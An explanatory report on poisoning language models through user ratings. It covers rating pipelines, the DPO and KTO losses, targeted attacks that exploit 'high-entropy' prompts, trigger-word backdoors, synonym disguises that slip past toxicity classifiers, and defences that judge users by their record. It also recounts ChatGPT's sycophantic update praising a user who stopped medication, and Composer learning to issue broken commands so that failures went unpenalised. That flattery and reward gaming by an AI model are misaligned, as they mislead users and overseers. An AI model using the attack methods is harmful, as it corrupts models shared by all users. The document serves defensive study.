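# Manipulating language models through user ratings: attacks, documented cases and robust aggregation

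## How user ratings become training data and what an attacker can control

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that produce text one fragment (a token) at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment. Companies first train these models on large collections of text, then on judgements of quality. Paid workers supply many of those judgements, and users supply others when they give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, score it, or pick the better of two answers. The company can store these ratings and use them to make similar answers more or less likely in the next version of the model. Because all users share that version, one person's rating can alter the answers other people get.

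Feedback poisoning means giving ratings to make the trained model behave as the rater wants, for instance by repeating a false claim or writing insecure code. Researchers have produced such effects in laboratory experiments. Ratings that users gave in good faith have also harmed deployed products. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI shipped an update to ChatGPT that gave too much weight to user approval. Neither the experiments nor these accidental failures count as deliberate attacks on a deployed product, and confirmed cases of such attacks are scarce.

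### From the button to the released model

When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's response, the provider logs the prompt (often the whole conversation up to that point), the response, and a label of +1 for a thumbs-up or −1 for a thumbs-down. A collection of these records is called preference data. Coding tools may collect labels without a rating button. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion model on live use, describes a modified editor plug-in that reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user edits something else or ten seconds pass without a Tab press. A rejection can therefore mean that the user disliked the suggestion or was simply away from the keyboard.

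Providers then discard part of the log. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, had language models grade the samples for its code-editing suggestions and removed the ambiguous or low-signal ones. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google also uses trained human reviewers, who assess whether responses in a subset of chats were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A reviewer who checks facts could stop a false claim at this point, but an automatic filter for unclear samples isn't designed to catch a fluent false answer with a thumbs-up, because such an answer is not unclear.

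The ratings that remain are combined with other training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage in unusual detail. The company fine-tunes a model that has finished its general training on ideal answers written by humans or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, several reward signals score each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response. OpenAI sets the relative weight of each signal, so a thousand hostile ratings could have a large effect or almost none, depending on a weight that outsiders do not know.

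A candidate model must still pass tests before OpenAI releases it to everyone. OpenAI runs standard question sets and safety evaluations, has staff try the model, then gives it to a small number of users and compares the results with those of the existing model. This comparison uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down totals, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. User ratings can therefore influence ChatGPT both through training and through the decision to release a model, although a rater can affect that decision only if they are among the few users given the candidate. By OpenAI's count, it released five major updates of this kind to GPT‑4o in roughly the model's first year.

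### What one rating does to the probabilities

The usual starting point for choices between two answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in quality into a probability of winning:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are two responses, and r(x, y) is a hidden score for the quality of response y to prompt x. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

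Nobody can observe r, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. They adjust the network to minimise −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), averaged over all the pairs in which a rater preferred a to b. A single choice nudges the score of a up and that of b down, and the scores of responses resembling them move too. Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

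average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β is a positive number that sets the price of drifting.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The best possible solution to the problem above has a known form:

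π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β · h(x, y) + β · log Z(x), with h(x, y) = log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of y. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training pushes down for each pair:

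L_DPO = −log σ(β · h(x, a) − β · h(x, b))

A lone thumbs-up does not fit this formula, because there is no second response to compare. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss for single responses marked good or bad. They named it Kahneman-Tversky optimization after the two psychologists whose theory of gains and losses inspired it. In compact form:

L_KTO = λ · (1 − σ(f · β · (h(x, y) − z)))

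The label f is +1 for a desirable response and −1 for an undesirable one. The reference point z is the average of h over the responses the model currently gives, so the loss compares h for this response with that average. The weight λ is λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones. As before, β controls how far the model strays from its frozen copy.

When KTO training starts, the model is identical to its copy, so for the pan-cleaning answer h and z are both 0 and the loss is λ_D/2. Only raising h can lower the loss, and the training step does this by increasing the probability of the answer's tokens given that prompt. Probabilities must sum to one, so other answers to the same question become slightly less likely. The step changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so answers about other pans or about rust may also change. In a dataset of N examples, this one rating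 contributes about 1/N of the average update to the weights.

The two losses give different weight to ratings that contradict the majority. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO scales each pair's gradient by σ(β · h(x, b) − β · h(x, a)), which grows when the model ranks the pair contrary to the label. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training. It is 0.88 if the model has come to favour the rejected response by 2 units, and 0.12 if it favours the preferred response by 2 units. A rating that contradicts the rest of the data therefore gains influence as training goes on. Differentiating the KTO loss gives the corresponding factor, σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) with t = β(h − z). It is 0.25 at the reference point, 0.10 two units away in either direction and 0.02 four units away, so a rating that the rest of the data heavily outweighs loses most of its influence.

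KTO matters here mainly because it learns only from good-or-bad labels, the cheapest kind of feedback to collect. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. A developer with few thumbs-ups can raise λ_D to compensate, but the same multiplier then applies to every thumbs-up from an attacker. It is uncertain how far laboratory results with either loss apply to a commercial chatbot, because OpenAI describes reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, and an experiment that trains on ratings alone does not measure their influence in such a mixture.

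### Levels of access

How much an attacker can do depends on which parts of the training record they control.

| Access | Typical holder | Prompt | Response text | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | Visitor who votes on outputs a platform displays | No | No | Yes |
| Prompt and rating | Ordinary chatbot user | Yes | Only through the prompt | Yes |
| Labelling pairs | Paid annotator | Usually no | Picks from two | Yes |
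| Whole examples | Insider, intruder, contributor to an open dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who can only rate responses has to wait for the model to produce one they want to promote. They can rate against their honest opinion or at random, but they can't reward a sentence the model never produces.

An ordinary chatbot user is in a better position to attack. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) define an attacker who chooses the prompt and the label, while the model always writes the response. This restriction is weaker than it looks, because chatbots follow instructions and a user can ask for almost any sentence. It still limits the attacker, for reasons related to entropy that are explained below.

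An annotator normally has less freedom than a user, because the employer supplies both the prompt and the two candidate responses. But the developer has paid for the annotators' labels and has reason to trust them, and a single worker may supply a noticeable share of the data. Annotators who also write prompts can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger.

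An attacker who can insert whole examples has no restrictions on what they contain. Hillel and colleagues call this privileged access and test it to find an upper bound on what preference tuning (training on ratings, by any of the methods above) can teach a model. A result at this level shows that the model will learn the inserted material, but not that a member of the public could insert it. Much of the older work on poisoning preference data assumed an attacker who controls both the query and the response. Experiments also vary the poisoning ratio, the share of training examples that comes from the attacker. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, one account may be unable to reach a ratio that is easy to set in a laboratory.

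Attackers differ in their aims as well as their access. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to make a specific change to the model. *LLM Hypnosis*, for example, tries to implant facts about an invented animal, false financial news, and a habit of switching off a security check in code. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants to make the model worse in general, for example by approving nonsense and rejecting good answers. Pre-release tests measure general decline, so a successful untargeted attack may produce a model that is never released. A model that has learned one false claim can score as well as before on every standard test, and its developer would have to ask about that claim to notice. Targeted ratings also all push the model in the same direction, whereas random ratings partly cancel out.

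### Random text and wavering models

Discussions of rating attacks use the word "entropy" in two different senses. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads its weight. In bits, it is −Σ p · log₂ p over all possible outcomes. A model that gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits over that choice, compared with 1 bit if it gives each answer half the time. If a model drew every token uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, the entropy would be 15.6 bits per token and the text would be gibberish.

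An attacker can reward the gibberish itself, a high-entropy response in the plain sense. The hope is that the model will drift toward incoherence. A chatbot user who tries this runs into a practical obstacle, which is that the model hardly ever produces random text unless someone requests it. A thumbs-up on requested nonsense mostly reinforces producing nonsense on request, and any spread to ordinary questions would have to come from generalisation. An attacker with access to whole examples can attach random text directly to an everyday question. (Random ratings of normal responses are another matter. That is label noise, and there the spread is in the clicks.)

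The second use of entropy is to find an ordinary prompt that the model answers inconsistently. Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to say that a solvent bank has failed. If they ask about the bank directly, the model almost never gives the false answer, so they have almost nothing to upvote. If they order the model to repeat the false sentence, it nearly always complies, but an upvote then has little effect, because a response at 99% probability can gain at most 0.01 in log-probability, compared with 0.69 for one at 50%. The attacker instead uses a prompt between these two, which sometimes produces the true sentence and sometimes the false one. They sample it repeatedly, upvoting the false sentence and downvoting the true one.

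Hillel and colleagues get this wavering by telling the model to flip a coin, and they describe the result as a "high-entropy state". They list three properties of an effective poisoned example. The prompt should resemble the question whose answer the attacker wants to corrupt, it should produce the false answer with non-negligible probability, and it should not produce it every time. The first condition is the hardest to be sure of, because the attacker rewards answers given inside an artificial game, and the attack works only if the preference carries over when another user later asks the plain question.

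### Which products learn from ratings

Most large providers reserve the right to train on ratings, and rating a response often overrides a user's other privacy settings. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who use ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex as individuals can opt out of training, but if they then rate a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or programming interface by default, but organisations can opt in. One setting gives their members a thumbs-down button in the Playground, OpenAI's testing console, and OpenAI uses it to collect the conversation up to that point. These policies only permit training on ratings, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirmed in 2025 that the company does use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to shape its models.

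Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has similar terms. When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the full conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* It uses other chats to improve Claude if the user has allowed it. Anthropic also stores feedback from its commercial products for up to five years, and that feedback can also become training data. If a user of Google's Gemini chatbot turns off the Keep Activity setting, Google does not train on future chats unless the user submits feedback. Google collects context with that feedback, including the last 24 hours of chats, and keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

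Anthropic unlinks feedback from user accounts before using it, and Google unlinks the copies it retains. This protects users but may make it harder to tell later whether fifty ratings came from fifty people or from one. Any limit on one person's influence would therefore have to be applied before the data is unlinked, or rely on a pseudonym that stays with the data afterward.

Coding products have moved faster than chat. Under the terms announced in GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (March 2026), the company trains on interaction data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, from 24 April unless the user opts out. Enterprise accounts are exempt. The data include thumbs ratings and the suggestions that users accept or modify.

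The code editor Cursor has gone furthest in shortening the time between collecting user feedback and releasing a model trained on it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a completion model that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions users accept. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next training step, while most other providers, by Jain's account, released new models every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor could ship a new version of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. Cursor turns user reactions into rewards and tests each version before release. An attacker on such a system would learn within a day whether a tactic had worked.

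Jain illustrates the training signal with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is p − 0.25, so training favours suggestions that more than a quarter of users accept. If honest users accept some insecure line of code 20% of the time, training will suppress it. But if an attacker sees 6.25% of its appearances and accepts every one, overall acceptance reaches 25%, and any larger share makes the average reward positive. Nobody can supply 6.25% of Cursor's total traffic, but a few accounts might supply that share for a line tied to an obscure software library. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and this calculation illustrates why rare topics are exposed rather than describing a known attack.

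Fast training loops also go wrong without attackers. Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

Some people who want to sabotage chatbots do it through web text instead of ratings. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reported on r/PoisonAI, a Reddit forum that started in January 2026 and had 34,000 users by August. Its members publish false text on web pages for AI search tools to find. Google's AI Overview supplied a backstory for their invented "Dr. Poi Sonai", and in June DuckDuckGo's search assistant presented an invented story of Donald Trump's death as fact. Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist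 cited by Exame, says the contamination is in the material the tool retrieves, and the model itself may be working correctly on bad information. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement that hopes future models will be trained on such text, which would change the models themselves. Neither account describes anyone rating responses, so these campaigns are evidence that people have a motive for feedback poisoning, but not that anyone has carried it out.

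## BlenderBot 3: learning from a public that included trolls

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter in the voice of a young American. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* reported that Tay's website had advertised that the bot got smarter the more people chatted with it. By Microsoft's account, this was a deliberate attack on a deployed product, but it was not feedback poisoning, because the attackers used messages rather than ratings.

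### What people could rate and how they behaved

Six years later, in August 2022, Meta put a 175-billion-parameter chatbot on a public web page for adults in the United States in order to learn from the public. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cited Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. Users could rate each of the bot's messages with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those who chose thumbs-down then picked a reason: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Users could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. Meta planned to retrain the model in large batches rather than live, which gave it a chance to filter the data before hostile ratings reached the model.

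In the first three and a half months, users shared 227,637 conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of users gave at least one rating, but only 2.3% of the bot's messages received a thumbs-up and 2.2% a thumbs-down.

To estimate how much of this traffic was hostile, Xu and colleagues used the bot's safety classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that rule, 26% of conversations were adversarial, and they estimated that about 30% of participants were. They admit that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary. At 2%, the share of conversations rises to 42%, and at 1%, it rises to 47%. In a conversation of average length (23 messages), two flagged messages exceed the 5% cut-off, and one exceeds the lower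 two. The people Meta recruited through a small advertising campaign before launch were much less hostile than those who came after the press coverage, many of whom wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive.

These percentages describe what people wrote, which is a poor guide to how they rated the bot's messages. Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge samples of the messages, with three workers judging each one. The workers found 23% of users' messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 5% in the rest. Thumbs-ups from adversarial conversations were less reliable than those from ordinary ones, but they still tended to go to better messages. The crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages that users liked in adversarial conversations and 77% of those they left unrated, compared with 92% and 85% in ordinary conversations. If the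 people who sent abuse had also inverted their ratings, the messages they liked would have been worse than average.

Thumbs-downs were harder to interpret. Crowdworkers rated as good 38% of the messages that users had marked off topic and 53% of those marked nonsensical. Users and crowdworkers disagreed this much in both kinds of conversation, and such disagreement can come from taste as easily as from malice. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback was genuine even in adversarial conversations. They did not identify a coordinated attempt to change the bot through its ratings, but averages like these could easily hide one by a small group.

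### Judging a user by the whole record

Meta still needed a way to decide which users to believe. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared methods that evaluate each example alone with methods that also use everything else the same user has submitted. Instead of training a chatbot, they tested the methods on a simpler task in which users submit sentences labeled "safe" or "unsafe" and a small classifier learns from those labels.

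Ju and colleagues used cross-validation to find bad labels without knowing the true ones. They split the sentences into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one, predicted the labels of the part left out, and repeated this until every sentence had a prediction. Per-example removal then deletes each sentence whose label differs from its prediction. However, a mismatch can mean either a dishonest label or a wrong prediction, and one sentence isn't enough to tell which.

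A calculation with invented numbers shows why the user's record helps. Suppose the predictions are right 80% of the time and a troll flips 80% of their labels. An honest user's labels will differ from the predictions 20% of the time, and the troll's 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Deleting every mismatch would remove a fifth of the honest labels and keep a fifth of the false ones. A single mismatch doesn't identify a troll, but over ten sentences the honest user averages two mismatches and the troll nearly seven. Rejecting anyone with five or more would catch 94% of such trolls and wrongly reject 3% of honest users, provided the prediction errors are independent.

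Per-user removal applies a rule of this kind and deletes everything the suspect submitted. That wastes the labels a part-time troll got right, so Ju and colleagues also tried a combined method, which rejects the worst users outright and then deletes individual mismatches from everyone else. A softer method gives each example a trust score:

trust(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · (average of f over the user's other examples)

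Here f(x) is the probability the classifier assigns to the label the user chose. At α = 1 only the example counts, and as α falls the user's record counts for more. The method deletes examples whose trust is below a threshold.

Ju and colleagues built their benchmark, SafetyMix, from sentences that crowdworkers had already labelled, and they simulated the users. Each run had 200 training sentences, about ten per user, and half the data came from trolls of a single type. The table gives the percentage error on clean test sentences, where guessing would give an error of 50%.

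| Method | No trolls | Trolls flip 80% of labels | Trolls mark all as safe | Trolls mark all as unsafe | Trolls label mostly at random | Trolls mark hard unsafe text as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4 | 31 | 21 | 22 | 16 | 21 |
| Per-example removal | 5 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Per-user removal | 6 | 23 | 20 | 21 | 13 | 38 |
| Combined removal | 5 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
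| Soft trust score | 4 | 15 | 17 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The combined method did best against most trolls. Against trolls who flipped 80% of their labels, it cut the error from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% possible with a perfect detector. Per-user removal, which relied on user history alone, did worse than per-example removal against the same trolls (23% error against 19%) because it discarded correct labels along with false ones. User history also added nothing against trolls who labelled mostly at random, where the combined and per-example methods both reached 8%.

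Ju and colleagues describe gaslight trolls, who submit only unsafe text that is hard to recognise and mark all of it as safe. Against these trolls, every removal method in the table left a higher error than doing nothing. Per-user removal deleted no honest examples and found 63% of the trolls' examples, yet its error was 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect that the lopsided data are part of the problem, since the training set contained no correctly labelled examples of hard-to-recognise unsafe text.

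This failure matters for feedback poisoning because a targeted attacker also approves of bad text that looks acceptable. Such an attacker could also hide among honest users. Under the invented numbers above, someone who gives nine honest labels for every false one produces mismatches 26% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from an honest user's 20% over a short record. Limiting how much each user can change the model would restrain that person without identifying them. An attacker who spreads the false ratings over fifty new accounts leaves too short a record on each one to judge.

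Ju and colleagues also tested the soft score on 527 user messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations that crowdworkers had judged. They replaced f with the output of an existing safety classifier and identified bad messages more accurately when they took the user's other messages into account. This supports the premise that trolls are repeat offenders, but the test covered rude or useless messages, not ratings, so it doesn't show that the method catches dishonest ratings in real use.

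### Training on the real traffic

That second test came in 2023, when Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot 3x, an improved version of the bot, on the public's conversations. They first trained a reward model to classify messages as good or bad. When it was trained only on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (94,428, minus a portion set aside for testing), its labels matched the crowdworkers' on 80.7% of test messages. Removing users whose ratings too often contradicted the cross-validated predictions raised this to 82.0%. This 1.3-point gain is much smaller than those on SafetyMix, where half the data came from trolls. It is unclear from these figures whether few of the real raters were dishonest or the filter missed most of them.

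Paid labels were far more useful than public ratings. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' judgements reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered public ratings raised that only to 89.2%. In a separate comparison, 1,931 paid labels alone outperformed all the public ratings. The test favours paid labels somewhat, because crowdworkers also supplied the answers. Still, a developer with a modest annotation budget could give public ratings very little weight with almost no loss in performance, which would also limit an attacker's influence.

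Xu and colleagues next used the labels to train a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot. They trained it to imitate good replies in the usual way, and applied a penalty called the Cringe loss to bad ones. For each token of a bad reply, this loss picks another token the model was likely to produce and raises that token's probability relative to the bad token's.

They compared several ways of using the traffic, scoring each by the share of replies that the reward model classified as good. Training the bot to imitate what users wrote, the closest equivalent to how attackers manipulated Tay, lowered its score from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training directly on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the score to 85.1%, but the bot's replies overlapped less with expert reference answers than before. The highest-scoring approach used the reward model to label all of the bot's messages,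 most of which nobody had rated, and reached 90.4%, then 94.5% after a second round. The size of the gain is uncertain because the reward model was used for both the training labels and the scores in this comparison.

None of this made the small bot safer. In the most adversarial conversations, 64.2% of the original bot's replies were safe, compared with 59.8% after training on the reward model's labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model mixed safety with too many other qualities, and that some unsafe messages had been approved as good examples. They then trained the bot to answer unsafe conversations with a polite change of subject. When this was always the same sentence, the bot overused it, and the reward model rated only 39.7% of its replies as good. Varying the sentence and penalising its use in harmless conversations brought that share back up to 90.4%, with 99.6% of replies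 safe in the most adversarial conversations. The same safety classifier selected the unsafe training examples and graded the replies, so the 99.6% figure should also be treated with caution.

For the full 175-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues ran three rounds of training. They discarded examples labelled good if the user had written unsafe messages in the conversation, a crude way to judge users by their behaviour. In human evaluation, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Across 957 new public conversations, thumbs-ups rose from 2.12% to 3.47% of messages and thumbs-downs fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. Xu and colleagues do not report a version trained without the user filter, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from ignoring trolls.

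The crowdworkers' evaluation used only conversations with safe beginnings, so the drop to 0.4% is weak evidence of how the large model treats people who try to provoke it. The separate safety classifier screened replies before users saw them. Retraining it on the public's conversations raised its score for detecting unsafe messages in those conversations from 51 to 98 out of 100, but its score on an older test of deliberately difficult unsafe sentences fell from 86 to 79. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still say inappropriate things, especially in response to adversarial prompts.

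### Automated users who write the training text

BlenderBot 3's trolls were people acting mostly on their own. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) studied what software posing as users could do to a chatbot that periodically retrains on its recent conversations. As with Tay, the attacker influences the chatbot by sending it messages. The chatbot learns to imitate the users' side of the conversation, so an insult the attacker sends becomes an example of how to reply.

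Weeks and colleagues attacked two small chatbots: DD-BART, which they built from a 140-million-parameter language model and a set of everyday dialogues, and a 400-million-parameter version of the original BlenderBot. Other chatbots played the honest users. The attacker's software joined a chosen share of the conversations, and all of its turns were toxic. The simplest attack used random lines from a collection of abusive tweets. The second used a chatbot that the team had trained on toxic Reddit comments, and the third used an ordinary language model prompted to reply rudely.

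When toxic software took part in 1% of conversations, it had almost no effect on how either bot answered polite messages. When the Reddit-trained attacker took part in 10% of conversations, 3.4% of DD-BART's replies to polite messages were toxic, and the share rose to 22% when it took part in 30%. BlenderBot's share at that highest level was 7.6%, perhaps because its developers had trained it on dialogues chosen for empathy and other good traits. The attacks had a larger effect on replies to hostile messages. Before the attack, fewer than 1% of each bot's replies to these messages were toxic. With 1% of conversations poisoned, up to 14% of DD-BART's replies and 5% of BlenderBot's were toxic. With 30% poisoned, the best attacks raised those shares to 61% and 43%. The classifier that counted toxic replies missed about a third of toxic text in testing, so the true figures are probably higher.

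The 30% of conversations poisoned in the simulation is close to the 26% of BlenderBot 3 conversations that Meta classed as adversarial. The comparison is loose, since Meta's rule required only a few flagged messages and the simulated attacker was toxic at every turn. Still, it suggests that a popular chatbot that copied its users without filtering could pick up a noticeable amount of abuse without an organised attack.

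Weeks and colleagues also planted a backdoor. The attacker's software sent a harmless message containing a trigger word, waited for the bot's answer, and replied with an insult. After training on data with 30% of conversations poisoned this way, DD-BART gave a toxic reply to 90% of harmless messages containing the trigger and 3% of those without it. For BlenderBot, the rate with the trigger was 2% when the insults were varied and 99.5% when they were more repetitive. A developer could more easily spot the repetitive insults by searching for duplicates.

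All the defences relied on a classifier to detect toxic text. One removed toxic examples before training, using either the researchers' own classifier or Perspective API, a widely used moderation service. Another also screened the bot's replies. A third kept the toxic examples but labelled them, so that the bot could later be told to produce non-toxic replies. To get past these defences, the attacker replaced words with synonyms until a different, publicly available classifier no longer flagged the text as toxic, which required no access to the defender's classifier. The table gives the percentage of hostile messages that drew a toxic reply when 30% of conversations were poisoned.

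| Defence | DD-BART, plain attack | DD-BART, disguised attack | BlenderBot, plain attack | BlenderBot, disguised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 56.8 | 40.1 | 33.8 |
| Researchers' filter before training | 5.9 | 36.7 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| Perspective API before training | 10.9 | 31.0 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Filter before training and on replies | 5.4 | 18.2 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| Toxic examples labelled | 6.6 | 33.5 | 2.1 | 16.4 |

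Every defence worked well against plain insults but much less well against disguised ones. The weakest, at least for DD-BART, were filtering only before training and labelling the toxic examples. Perspective API needed a stricter setting even for the plain attack, because it caught only 17% of the toxic text at its recommended threshold. Against the disguised backdoor, the double filter held DD-BART to 13% and BlenderBot to 0.2%, but the BlenderBot figure is low partly because the disguise was weak and got past the defender's classifier only 16.5% of the time.

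Weeks and colleagues simulated conversations but not user accounts, so they could not test whether judging users by their record would have caught the software. A program that insults the bot at every turn in thousands of conversations would be easy to catch this way if it used one account, but harder if it used thousands of accounts.

These results date from when many chatbots learned by imitating conversation. Xu and colleagues had already pointed out that this method doesn't suit an assistant, because its users give it instructions, which it shouldn't learn to imitate. Later research, such as the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments of 2025, concerns assistants that learn from judgements of their own replies.

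## A ChatGPT update that over-weighted approval, and an experiment that reproduces the effect

In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update that made it flatter users. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that a model praises or agrees with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. The ratings behind the change came from ordinary users who liked the answers they approved, and no attacker was involved.

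OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT‑4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints followed right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, recounts that one user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists more worrying reports from users. In one, ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. In another, a user had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth. Simon Willison, a developer who follows AI risks, told Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions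 based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Changes that looked harmless one at a time

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier chats) and fresher data. To make better use of feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In an early assessment published on 2 May, OpenAI said that each change "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It said that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user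 ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points more on user approval. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the net reward for flattery is

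2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

This is negative when w is below one third. Suppose three changes each move 12% of the total weight from the primary signal to approval. The net reward is −0.64 after one change and −0.28 after two, so training still discourages flattery. After all three it is +0.08, and training begins to encourage flattery. The example shows how a modest shift in weights can reverse the direction of training, although fresher data would not act on a model as simply as a weight does.

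Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause than OpenAI was. They write that OpenAI's teams examined the components of the update and traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither they nor OpenAI say how much weight this signal had or describe the most direct test, which would be to retrain the same model without it.

If the thumbs signal was new in April, it was probably not the only cause of the flattery, because the version OpenAI restored, released in late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

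OpenAI's statements leave some doubt about how new the signal was. In its first report, a few days before the longer one, OpenAI said it generally uses thumbs ratings to teach its models how to behave, and that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The two reports are compatible if OpenAI used the ratings differently or gave them less weight when training earlier models, but it did not explain the difference.

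### Why the release tests did not stop it

OpenAI had made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH won the A/B tests, which compare versions on small groups of users. According to four employees who spoke to The New York Times, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

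The update also did well on OpenAI's offline question sets, but none of the sets used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The only warning came from people who talked to the model. Some of the staff who did the hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said that this version felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that before the release, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI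 chose to rely on good metrics despite the unease of a few experts, which it later called the wrong decision.

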